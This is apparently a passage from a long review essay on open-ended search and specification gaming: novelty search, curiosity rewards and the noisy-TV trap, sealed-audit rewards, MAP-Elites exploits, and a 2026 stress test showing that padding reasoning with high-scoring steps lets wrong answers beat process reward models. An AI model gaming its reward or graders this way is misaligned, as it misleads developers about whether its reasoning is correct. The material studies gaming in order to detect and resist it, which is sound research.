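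Lehman and Stanley want to show that a search can use many kinds of information and that their field has concentrated almost entirely on one. They deny that novelty search is simply "better" than searching for an objective, and they don't claim that it is easier to use. In their 2008 paper, they say that the experimenter must fit the novelty measure to the problem, just as with a fitness function, and that changing the measure will change how the search behaves.

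Novelty search also does not tend to refine solutions. Once a robot has walked across the floor in a certain way, a slightly faster version earns a high reward only if its behaviour counts as new. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find an approximate solution and then an objective to improve it, or rewarding both at once. Mouret's experiments support rewarding both, since combining novelty with fitness produced more exact solutions, although novelty alone was faster.

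Some problems may not suit novelty search. Lehman and Stanley give the example of pattern classification, where a program sorts inputs into categories. A classifier has no body or maze walls to limit what it can do, so the search could keep finding new ways to sort the inputs without getting closer to a useful one. One possible remedy is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet to reproduce. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all must reproduce to continue their lineages.

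### The position in 2025 and 2026

Stanley still defends the central claim that ambitious objectives can blind people to the stepping stones that make breakthroughs possible, according to the description of *The Trap of the Objective* (2025), a podcast interview with him. Night Science's interview, *Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley*, applies the same idea to scientific discovery. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) describes stepping stones as the dominant theoretical framing for open-ended discovery, but proposes measuring progress by the emergence of reusable skills instead.

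Lehman and Stanley broaden their criticism of machine learning in *Evolution and the Knightian Blind Spot of Machine Learning* (2025), written with several colleagues. They argue that the field largely overlooks Knightian uncertainty, an economist's term for uncertainty that nobody can quantify. For example, they would not expect a self-driving car trained only in the United States to cope on British roads, yet human drivers manage the change, and invasive species thrive in places where they did not evolve. They attribute part of the difference to the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning, whose assumptions limit how it deals with situations nobody foresaw, and recommend open-ended search as one way to address this. Their 2011 criticism was about scores that can hide the route to a known goal, while this one is about systems that will face situations nobody knows in advance.

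Both men now work at Lila Sciences, a company building laboratories run by AI, where Stanley leads a team of nine. The company quotes his current definition of open-endedness as a divergent search that "continues to produce interesting discoveries indefinitely", ideally with the discoveries growing more interesting over time. In 2011, he and Lehman were willing to define it as the continual production of novelty. The new definition rules out the robot that merely stops at another point in the maze, but it requires some way to judge what is interesting. The team plans to cover that problem in a white paper, as one of four areas of research.

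Their practice has also moved closer to ordinary goals. The team's projects include new RNA medicines and quantum dots (tiny crystals used in electronics). David D'Ambrosio, a team member, says a grounded goal helps focus the research, and he calls quality-diversity algorithms, which reward success as well as variety, the field's "bread and butter". This fits the limits Lehman and Stanley accepted in 2011 better than the book's broader attack on objectives. But the company's account is promotional and includes no comparison between these methods and conventional search.

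### What the argument implies about gaming

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 argument is about deception. They do not claim in that paper that novelty search prevents specification gaming, or discuss gaming as a separate problem. Their closest example is the toppling robot, which also fits the usual definition of gaming. They treat the toppling as a deceptive local optimum because they assume walking would score higher if the search could find it.

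The walking experiment gives some reason to hope that novelty search helps with exploits of that kind. A smaller share of its runs failed to produce a regular gait, and its robots also travelled further by the original measure. Neither this experiment nor the maze experiments tested exploits that score higher than the intended solution.

Lehman and Stanley still used the written goal to pick the best results. They ranked the walking robots by distance, so a robot that covered 20 metres without walking would have come first, even though novelty search had not favoured it for its distance.

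Novelty is also a measure that someone has to write down, and the program selects for it as persistently as any other. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) objects that novelty search therefore only replaces one objective, task performance, with another, behavioural novelty. Lehman and Stanley partly conceded this in 2008, when they described their method as having no objective other than finding new behaviours. They can reply that novelty has no fixed target. Each discovery lowers the reward for repeating it, so a population cannot settle permanently on one exploit the way Sims's creatures settled on falling over. It can still move on to another exploit if the descriptor registers that exploit as new.

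## The case that gaming moves into the measure of novelty

Critics who regard novelty as just another written score conclude that specification gaming will continue under it. The designer wants behaviours that lead to something useful, but the program measures only each one's distance from earlier ones, and a strong search will find the easiest way to increase that distance.

Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search, have since made a version of this criticism themselves. In *OMNI*, they and their colleagues (Zhang et al., 2023) apply Goodhart's law to measures of novelty and diversity. They warn that an agent might exploit a novelty measure by producing "superficially different but ultimately trivial solutions". They doubt that any hand-written formula can capture what makes a result interesting, and propose using a trained language model to judge this instead.

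Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable rewards concerns fixed rewards, but the novelty score for a behaviour falls as the archive fills with similar ones, so the theorem does not settle whether novelty can be gamed. A search can game a fixed score with one exploit, but to game novelty it must keep finding easy variations that score as new, and whether it can depends on the problem.

### A maze without outer walls

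Lehman and Stanley suspected that novelty search would do worse on a problem that put few limits on behaviour. They removed two outer walls from their hard maze, so that a robot could drive out into empty space, and ran novelty search and fitness-based search 100 times each. Novelty search solved the maze in 5 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the walls in place, novelty search had succeeded in 39 of 40 runs.

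In the closed maze, a robot that keeps hitting walls stops where others have stopped before, so the easiest way to reach a new place is to learn to steer around them. Outside the maze, a slight change of direction is enough. Suppose the maze is a square 10 units across and a robot that leaves it can drive 100 units before its time runs out. The two farthest points inside the maze are about 14 units apart, a squared distance of 200. Two robots that leave by the same gap and drive straight on headings ten degrees apart finish about 17 units apart, a squared distance of about 300, though neither has learned anything about walls. The archive would slowly fill the empty ground as it grew, but that ground has more than a hundred times the area of the maze.

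Critics of novelty search can point out that the success rate fell from nearly every run in the first maze to one in twenty in the second, although only the surroundings had changed and the novelty formula was the same. On this reading, the walls had acted as an objective by confining the search to behaviours the designer cared about. Robots that wandered off were gaming the specification, because they satisfied the written rule but not the designer's intention.

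Defenders of novelty search can reply that searching with an objective did no better. Fitness-based search solved the open maze in 2 runs out of 100, and Lehman and Stanley conclude that it is not necessarily a workable alternative even where novelty search fails. They had also predicted novelty search's failure before they ran the test. The result shows that a search can game a novelty score, but it gives no reason to go back to scoring robots by their distance from the goal.

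The wandering robots did less harm than an ordinary exploit, because a robot far outside the maze has plainly not reached the goal. Sims's falling towers, by contrast, had the highest speeds in the population, so anyone who trusted the score would have accepted them. Gaming a novelty score mostly wastes search time, as long as someone can recognise success.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

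A more persistent form of the same problem occurs in reinforcement learning. An agent may earn reward very rarely, for example only when it reaches the exit of a maze, so designers often add an intrinsic reward computed from the agent's own experience. A common kind, called curiosity, is based on surprise. A model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns a reward equal to the model's error. The model keeps training as the agent explores, so familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward.

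Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as a squared error:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, φ turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, and f is the model's prediction of that list. The agents trained in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, with no reward except this one. With one choice of φ, they collected more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. They learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which the model already predicted well. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

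Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works in these games because their designers laid them out to lead a player onwards. In a few games the curious agents did worse than random play. The games seem to have limited where curiosity could lead the agents, much as the outer walls limited where the maze robots could go.

A curiosity reward based on prediction error fails when something stays unpredictable however long the model trains. Suppose a pixel on a television screen turns black (0) or white (1) with equal chance at each step. The model's best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. A door that opens at the press of a button might produce an error of 1 the first time and almost none once the model has learned how the door works. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore end up watching the television. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

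Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a virtual maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An agent with only that reward never found the goal, while an agent that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

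The experiment shows that the trap exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. The results are averages of three runs, and Burda and colleagues built the test because they had not seen the problem in their games. But they point out that the trap does not require true randomness, because a model too weak to learn a pattern, or an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, produces the same lasting errors.

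### The problem since 2018

One early remedy was to estimate how much of the error comes from noise that no training can remove, and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that, in a small grid world, a television greatly reduced the number of states that ordinary curious agents visited but hardly affected agents trained this way.

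Another remedy, random network distillation, has the model predict the output of a second network whose random settings never change. That output is fixed for any given screen, but each new screen of static is still an input that the model has not seen. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that agents using the method still earned their largest curiosity rewards from the television. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), such an agent spent two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent trained by a rival method, but its success rate fell by only about 11 per cent, against 8 per cent for the rival.

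Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call exploration in the presence of such noise an open problem. In one of their tests, an agent drives a simulated car in a valley, and an extra action freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited, averaging over five runs. These are the results for six of the seven methods they compared:

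| What earns the agent a reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, on features tied to the agent's own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
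| Improvement in the model's predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The method that subtracts estimated noise had worked against the television in the grid world, but it lost 60 per cent of its coverage here. A method that works against one kind of noise may therefore fail against another.

The distance-based method is the one in the table most similar to novelty search, because it compares each observation with the nearest one in a memory. In a separate test with images of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that the method kept favouring a transition to a randomly chosen digit over a transition that was always the same. Novelty search would be vulnerable to the same problem if its behaviour descriptor included the picture on the screen. A descriptor that records only where the robot stops would exclude the television, but the designer would have to know in advance that the picture did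 not matter.

Researchers were still designing tests for this problem in 2026. *CIG* (2026) uses televisions that the agent itself switches, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. In the *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) experiments, raw prediction error failed completely once noise was present.

### Pass-or-fail conditions

In a 2010 paper, Lehman and Stanley addressed the open maze by adding a minimal criterion to novelty search. The program rewards a behaviour for being new only if it meets a basic condition. They reported that in two maze experiments this combination found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

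For the maze with missing walls, an obvious condition to add to the selection rule is that the robot must stop inside the original boundary. Driving off into empty space then earns nothing, so the condition serves the same purpose as the missing walls.

A minimal criterion has an advantage over a score because candidates only pass or fail. A candidate that passes easily gains nothing over one that barely passes, so the criterion itself creates no pressure towards extremes. The criterion also keeps its threshold fixed, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's model of Goodhart's law, the worst damage comes from raising the threshold.

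Rewarding novelty still creates selection pressure, now toward as many different ways of passing as possible. Suppose Sims had required only that a creature move one metre, and had rewarded novelty among those that did. A creature shaped like a tall tower would have passed by falling over. If the descriptor recorded direction, a tower that fell to the left and one that fell to the right would have counted as different discoveries. Creatures that walked would have passed too, so the towers might not have taken over the population, but the rule would not have removed them.

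The designer also has to foresee trivial variation to forbid it, and forbidding too much brings back deception. For example, a rule that each attempt to escape a finger trap must leave the fingers looser than before would reject the inward push that releases them. The criterion works best when the designer can say what is irrelevant without knowing what the solution looks like, as with the empty space around the maze.

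### Rewarding learning instead of surprise

Another reply is to keep curiosity but reward the agent when its model's predictions improve. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this idea, known as learning progress, in 1991. On the random pixel, the model's average error is 0.25 both before and after training, so the reward is zero. On the door, the error falls from 1 to 0, so the agent earns a reward of about 1 and then has a reason to move on.

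Improvement is hard to measure because the program has no direct access to the average error. In *Curiosity-Critic*, the 1991 version of the reward left the model with a larger average error than random exploration did. That version took its baseline from single samples, so chance differences between successive noisy observations could look like progress.

Hou and colleagues try to solve this with a second network, which learns to predict the expected error of the model's previous version. The agent's reward is that expected error minus the current error. In the handwritten-digit test, the reward fell to zero for both the random and the predictable transition after about 150 steps. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, agents visited 1,434 states when one wall displayed flickering noise, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. Each was the highest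 count of any method tested in that condition. Without noise, the distance-based method did best, with 1,276 states.

They also prove, under assumptions that include normally distributed noise, that the reward is zero only if the model has learned nothing, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. The result sets a minimum on the reward but no maximum, so it does not rule out a large reward for a small gain in information, which is the case that matters for gaming.

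Even a perfect measure of learning could reward an agent for learning worthless facts. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that spends forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. There are more than 3.6 million ways to order ten pieces in a row. A model that worked out the general rule would soon have nothing more to learn from them, but one that learned each arrangement separately could keep improving for a very long time, so its agent would be rewarded for longer.

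### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later recast the idea in terms of compression. The agent adds the number of bits needed to describe its model to the number needed to describe all its past observations using that model. It gets a reward when learning reduces this total. For example, a thousand alternating zeros and ones can be compressed to a short rule, but a thousand coin tosses have to be stored almost in full.

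Counting the model's own size helps with the silverware. Memorising another arbitrary arrangement lengthens the model by about as much as it shortens the data, so the agent gains nothing. But an agent that produces its own observations could still write out long strings with simple hidden rules and then earn a reward for finding each rule. These discoveries would be worthless even though they really did compress the data.

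In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) raise the separate objection that measures of progress come too late, because a system finds out how much it could gain from a task only after spending the effort to learn it. They propose defining interestingness as the compression progress the system can expect in future. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer program agree with the trend.

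A search that followed this rule would abandon static fairly soon, since static never produces a breakthrough. It would also tend to abandon problems that need long effort before any breakthrough. Lehman and Stanley found a similar fault in objectives, which lead a search to discard stepping stones that have not yet produced progress. The proofs also don't cover gaming, because they assume that the objects come from a fixed distribution. An agent that makes its own objects could keep producing small breakthroughs so that its current task always looked promising.

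### A sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, claim that the right kind of measurement closes these loopholes. They score the model on a fixed body of test data, the sealed audit, which the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. If E(θₜ) is the model's error on the audit after step t, the reward for that step is

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

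The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added, so the total equals the first error minus the last. Suppose the error goes from 3.0 to 2.4, back up to 2.7, and then down to 2.0. The rewards are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1.0, the overall improvement. If the program counted negative rewards as zero, the total would be 1.3, and an agent could raise it without limit by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

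The rule also limits the reward an agent can get from noise, because no model can reduce its error on random data below a fixed minimum. A real audit contains only a sample of test cases. If the error on that sample is within Δ of the true error for every model the agent could reach, the total reward overstates the true improvement by at most 2Δ.

Mittal and Gupta tested the audit reward on a program that chose its own training material from 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of pure noise. Noise made up 50.4 per cent of the program's training when the reward was prediction error, and 21.9 per cent with the audit reward. Random choice would have given 25 per cent. An older curiosity method gave only 17.9 per cent, but its model ended up less accurate.

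The final accuracies were also close, at 0.387 with the audit reward, 0.376 with random choice, and 0.391 for a program that trained only on the learnable puzzles. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead is narrow. The experiment gives strong evidence that a reward for prediction error can draw a program to noise, and weaker evidence that the audit reward leads it to good choices about what to learn.

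They also broke each condition of their theorem on purpose:

- When the program ignored negative rewards, it recorded 1.4 points of progress while true performance got slightly worse.
- When it measured progress on data the agent had selected, it overstated the improvement about fortyfold.
- When it trained directly on the audit data, it recorded a gain of 2.39, although fresh test cases showed a loss of 1.50.
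- An attacker who saw only the released scores, with 8,000 queries against 200 test cases, exceeded the 2Δ limit in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores was enough to stop the attack.

The audit therefore needs protection for as long as the search runs. But even a perfectly protected audit does not correct a misspecified measure, because the cancelling works for any fixed measure, good or bad. If Sims had rewarded his creatures' lineages for every increase in ground speed and penalized them for every decrease, each total would have equalled the final speed minus the initial one, and the falling towers would still have won. Mittal and Gupta describe their contribution as "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee", and add that the audit may not capture everything its users care about.

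A fixed audit is also an objective, which someone has to write before the search begins. An agent that discovers something the audit does not cover gets no credit for it, however valuable the discovery. Novelty search was meant to reward such discoveries, so a designer who adopts the audit protects against false progress but gives up much of the reason for abandoning objectives.

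## The case for keeping an objective and storing varied solutions

Quality-diversity search keeps a written objective but limits which candidates compete on it. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, as in novelty search, and each candidate has to outscore only those that behaved similarly. A slow hopping robot survives if no other hopper is faster, even if the walking robots are. The search returns a collection of solutions, typically a few thousand, instead of one winner.

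According to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), researchers first built quality-diversity algorithms to overcome deception by keeping the population varied in ways unrelated to the score. Supporters of the method therefore agree with Lehman and Stanley that selecting by score can discard stepping stones, but they disagree that the score should be dropped. A quality-diversity program keeps a faster version of a gait it has already found, while novelty search gives little reward for one.

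Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that engineers often cannot capture what they want in a simple score, so they run the optimiser, look at the result, change the score and run it again. Even then, they rarely use the highest-scoring solution unchanged. A varied collection lets them choose by criteria that the score leaves out, such as appearance or ease of manufacture. If this is right, a misspecified objective should do less harm in a quality-diversity search, because the engineers make the final choice themselves.

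### MAP-Elites step by step

The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, began as a way to draw a picture. Mouret and his colleagues wanted to plot how good solutions were distributed over a range of features, and the simple program they wrote for the purpose turned out to be an effective search. It works as follows:

1. The designer divides the range of each number in the descriptor into intervals, which produces a grid of cells.
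2. The program generates some random candidates, runs each one, and records its score and its descriptor.
3. It files each candidate in the cell that matches its descriptor. If the cell is empty, the candidate goes in. If not, the program keeps whichever of the two scores higher.
4. It picks a stored solution at random, makes an altered copy, runs the copy and files it by the same rule. It repeats this step until the budget runs out.

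The score matters only in the third step. The program is equally likely to pick any stored solution as a parent, whatever its score. A copy can also land in a different cell from its parent. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that a robot's gait for turning right is useless for walking forward, but a search for gaits in every direction can keep it, and it may later lead to a good forward gait.

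Storing varied solutions helps with the deceptive four-bit score from earlier. That score falls with each added one until the string reaches the intended 1111, so a simple climber with two ones never adds a third. Suppose the descriptor is the number of ones, so the grid has five cells. MAP-Elites keeps a string with three ones because no other string in its cell scores higher. Eventually the program copies it, flips the remaining zero and finds 1111. But the descriptor has to suit the problem. If it were the last two bits, the four cells could fill with 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011, none of which can become 1111 by flipping one bit.

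Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, found that MAP-Elites was much better than an ordinary evolutionary search at finding high-scoring solutions across a range of behaviours. It also beat an evolutionary search that rewarded diversity. On a real soft robot arm, 640 trials with MAP-Elites tended to give better results than 729 trials spaced evenly over the possible settings. The comparison with ordinary search somewhat favours MAP-Elites, because ordinary search is designed to find one good solution rather than to cover the range.

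Covering the range takes many evaluations. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that researchers typically allow MAP-Elites 20 million evaluations to find about 15,000 effective gaits for a six-legged robot, or more than 1,300 for each gait. The grid also grows quickly with the length of the descriptor. A descriptor of fifty numbers, each divided into only two intervals, would produce about 10¹⁵ cells, and the empty grid alone would take up four petabytes of memory. Designers can fix the number of cells in advance, but most still describe behaviour with a handful of numbers, and their choice of numbers affects what happens to exploits.

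### When an exploit stays in one cell and when it fills the grid

Take the buggy score from earlier, where each one earns a point but a 3-point bonus for a final 00 puts the exploit 1100 ahead of the intended 1111. Suppose MAP-Elites runs until each cell holds the best string of its kind. The contents of the grid then depend on the descriptor:

| Descriptor | Strings in the four cells, with their scores |
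|---|---|
| Last two bits | 1100 (5), 1101 (3), 1110 (3), 1111 (4) |
| First two bits | 0000 (3), 0100 (4), 1000 (4), 1100 (5) |

If the descriptor is the last two bits, every string that collects the bonus belongs in the same cell. A string that exploits the bug fills that cell, but it can't replace 1111, which is in a different one. If the descriptor is the first two bits, a string in any cell can end in 00 and collect the bonus. All four cells end up with strings that use the bug, and 1100 replaces 1111.

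A cell holds an exploit when the best exploit that fits it outscores the best honest solution that does. An exploit stays in a few cells if it requires a particular behaviour that the descriptor records, but spreads if it works equally well with any behaviour the descriptor can record. If Sims had used MAP-Elites with body height in the descriptor, his falling towers would have filled the cells for tall creatures, and short crawlers would have remained in the others. If the descriptor had been direction of travel instead, towers that fell in different directions could have filled every cell.

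An isolated exploit may still have the highest score in the grid, so a program that automatically returned the highest-scoring solution would return the exploit. Isolation helps only if somebody looks at the other cells, which is easy with four strings but unlikely with 15,000 gaits. A designer could look for cells that score far above their neighbours, but a real breakthrough would stand out in the same way.

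An algorithm can also fill a grid with easy tricks that don't score well. Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, compared five algorithms on four simulated walking robots. The score mainly rewarded forward speed, and the descriptor recorded how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They note that a robot can reach most of the cells by standing in place and lifting its feet. MAP-Elites filled at least 98 per cent of the cells in every task. On a two-legged walker it filled nearly all of them, but its best robot scored 989 on average, well below the 2,500 used as the threshold for having learned to walk.

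Under novelty search, robots that stand and lift their feet would count as full successes. In a quality-diversity grid they score badly, and any robot that really walks can replace them. This is a good reason to keep the objective, as long as it ranks the intended solution above the trick, as it did for these robots but would not have done for Sims's towers.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

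The best-known surprise from MAP-Elites comes from a project to make a six-legged robot that could keep walking after being damaged. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) first used a simulator to build a large store of different gaits, so that a robot with a broken leg or motor would have alternatives to try. The descriptor had six numbers, each giving the fraction of time one foot spent on the ground, and MAP-Elites searched for the fastest gait for every combination.

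With five levels each, six numbers allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (2017) describes a grid of that size for a different six-number descriptor. One of the combinations was a gait in which no foot touched the ground. The researchers did not expect a robot to walk that way, but the program found a solution. According to Lehman and colleagues, a video showed the team that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

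The elbow-walking gait can reasonably be called a discovery. The robot traveled over the ground, which is what the score measured and what the team wanted, whereas Sims's towers stopped moving once they had fallen. The gait also did not displace a better one, since the team had no other way of walking without foot contact. Lehman and colleagues list it among the solutions that researchers had not considered or had thought impossible. A search for only the fastest gait would probably never have found it, because it would have had to be faster than every ordinary gait.

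Whether the elbow-walking gait counts as an exploit depends on what the descriptor was for. Tjanaka and colleagues explain that a robot with a damaged foot can switch to a stored gait that did not use that foot. Foot contact therefore indicates how much a gait depends on each leg. The elbow-walker scores zero for all six feet, although its legs still carry it. A gait recorded as needing no feet could fail immediately if the robot had lost the use of a leg at the hip, but it might suit a robot that had lost only the foot.

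So the elbow-walker met the objective as intended but may have gamed the descriptor. Settling this would require testing the gait on robots with different injuries to see whether zero foot contact predicts that a robot can do without the leg. Whether to call this gaming matters less than the difference between the two measures, because a designer who checks only that the scores in a grid were legitimately earned can still be wrong about what kind of solution each cell contains.

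### Lucky evaluations

A solution can also win its cell by chance. In many simulations the robot's starting position or the physics varies a little from run to run, so the same controller gets different scores. MAP-Elites normally runs each candidate once and keeps that score. A mediocre controller that has one very good run will hold its cell until another controller beats the recorded score, even if it never performs as well again.

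Tjanaka and colleagues watched their best hopping robot from MAP-Elites hop forward a few steps and fall down, although its recorded score was 2,648.31, above the 2,500 that marked success. Each algorithm had a budget of a million runs, and the researchers had tested every candidate only once to save computing time.

They then ran each stored solution ten more times. On average, the hopper solutions scored 509 points below their recorded scores, a drop of about a third. The gap was 339 points for a simulated half-cheetah and 109 for a four-legged robot. Other algorithms also overstated scores, to different degrees. One had a gap of only 4 points on the four-legged robot but 435 on the hopper.

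A simple calculation shows how luck builds up in recorded scores. Suppose 100 candidates for a cell would each average 1,000 points, but single runs vary with a standard deviation of 200. The best of the 100 recorded scores will be about 1,500. A better candidate that averages 1,200 will then beat the recorded score only about one time in fifteen. After 10,000 of the mediocre candidates, the score to beat would be about 1,770, so a longer search makes it harder for the better solution to enter the cell.

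One remedy is to run each candidate several times and file it by its average score. With 32 runs each, the standard deviation of that score in the example falls from 200 to about 35. The best of the 100 mediocre candidates then scores about 1,090, and the candidate that averages 1,200 almost always wins. But this takes 3,200 runs instead of 100.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*, tested this trade-off under a fixed budget of 16,384 runs per generation. Running each candidate 32 times made MAP-Elites' recorded scores much more trustworthy, but it could then try only 512 candidates per generation. On a task where a four-legged robot has to get around a trap, it searched so inefficiently that its total score was far below that of the paper's own method.

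Their method starts from a stored solution, tests 512 slight variations, and moves in the direction that generally scored better. It stores only the solution it arrives at, which reduces the influence of any one lucky run. Flageat and colleagues also tried a version that submitted all the variations to the grid as well. Its recorded scores were badly inflated, because each variation was run only once and every extra run was another chance for a lucky score.

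Other remedies spread the runs more carefully:

- Some programs spend more runs on some candidates than on others. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) reports that this costs less than a fixed number of runs but is still much slower than plain MAP-Elites.
- *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) proposes re-testing only the solutions already in the grid. The program periodically empties the grid, runs each solution once more and files it again by its running average. Some solutions then move to other cells, so the program keeps several in each cell to avoid leaving gaps.
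- One of the methods compared in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) lowers the score of solutions whose behaviour is hard to reproduce.

A researcher can also leave the search unchanged and correct the grid afterwards. Flageat and colleagues ran every stored solution another 512 times and filed them all again in an empty grid. For a grid of 1,024 cells, that would take about 524,000 runs, more than half of Tjanaka and colleagues' budget for a whole search.

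None of these remedies removes an exploit. Repeated runs average out luck, but a tall tower falls just as fast each time. A penalty for unreliable behaviour could even favour the towers, since a rigid body falls in much the same way every time, whereas an early attempt at walking may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Re-testing is worthwhile where scores are noisy, but getting the same high score again only rules out luck.

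### Using an archive to look for exploits

Sometimes the designer wants exploits in the grid, because the aim is to find the weaknesses of a finished system. The score can then measure how badly the system fails, so that each cell holds the worst failure of its kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applied this method to a program trained to play simulated football. The grid divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and the search looked for situations in each cell where the program did much worse than a reference player. Others have built archives of prompts that make language models misbehave, using a second language model as the judge.

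In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used MAP-Elites to test process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a piece of written reasoning, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to rank answers or to train other models, so a model trained this way could game its training by raising its score without reasoning correctly.

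Shihab and Afrin started with correct solutions to school mathematics problems and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall score. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five strengths. They tested one model, first using the mean of its step scores as the overall score and then using the minimum. With 107 solutions and 45 attempts on each, the search found 44 exploits under the mean and 1 under the minimum. The largest increase was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

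Almost all the damage came from padding. Suppose the four steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, for a mean of 0.8. An edit changes the last step to a wrong answer that scores 0.2, and adds four harmless steps that score 0.95 each. The mean rises to 0.825, so the wrong solution beats the right one. The minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In general, adding m steps with a mean score of u to k steps with a mean of r changes the overall mean by

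m / (k + m) × (u − r)

which is positive whenever the new steps score better than the old average. No added step can raise the minimum. A control experiment supported this explanation. It produced 47 exploits, all from edits that included padding and none from edits that only introduced errors.

The minimum did less well on harder problems, where the search found 41 exploits under the mean and 19 under the minimum. But those 19 were much milder. The largest raised the score by about 0.02, compared with 0.23 under the mean. Results from a second model showed even more clearly that counting exploits can mislead. The search found exploits in all 25 cells, compared with 10 for the first model, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. Shihab and Afrin counted any increase as an exploit, and a modest threshold would have removed all of these.

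### What coverage can guarantee

An auditor who finds and repairs the exploits in 96 per cent of the cells may still leave a severe one in the rest. Shihab and Afrin tested this on an artificial grid of 576 cells, where they knew the severity of the exploit in each cell and the worst was rated 1. They let MAP-Elites explore the grid and reduced the severity of the exploit in every cell it reached to 0.017.

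| Runs | Cells found and repaired | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

Between 55 and 82 per cent coverage, the worst case did not improve. At 96 per cent it was still 0.616, because one of the few cells the search had missed happened to be a bad one.

Coverage does limit the average. Let p be the share of cells repaired, ε (the Greek letter epsilon) the worst severity left inside them, and U the worst severity outside them. Then

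average severity ≤ p × ε + (1 − p) × U

At 96 per cent coverage this gives 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.616, or about 0.04. The average is low because few cells are bad, but an optimiser that looks for the highest score does not choose cells at random and can go straight to the worst one. The formula also assumes that the repair does not make the other cells worse. If it does, U has to include the increase.

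Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on coverage alone can do better for the worst case. If all the cells start out equally severe and the auditor perfectly repairs every cell but one, the worst severity stays the same, however large the grid is.

To guarantee a limit on the worst case, an auditor needs to know how far any possible exploit can be from one already checked. Suppose every exploit lies within a distance d of a checked one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance. If no checked exploit has a severity above ε, then no exploit can have a severity above ε + L × d. When Shihab and Afrin put rough estimates from the first model into this formula, the limit was 0.48 whether they counted 5 or 20 cells as checked. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25.

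They do not offer even that last figure as a guarantee. Two texts in the same cell can be very different, and finding one exploit in a cell does not mean it is the worst one there. The grid would also leave out any type of attack that nobody thought of. The same limits apply when a designer inspects an ordinary MAP-Elites grid for cheating, since a full grid shows that the search visited every cell but not that it found everything a cell could contain.

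### Whether the variety helped

In this test, with the same number of attempts, random edits and a systematic pass through the grid each found exploits in 12 of the 25 cells, compared with 10 for MAP-Elites and only 3 for a search for the single strongest exploit. Searching widely therefore helped, but breeding new attacks from stored ones added nothing. But 45 attempts could cover this small grid nearly twice, so the result may not hold for larger grids.

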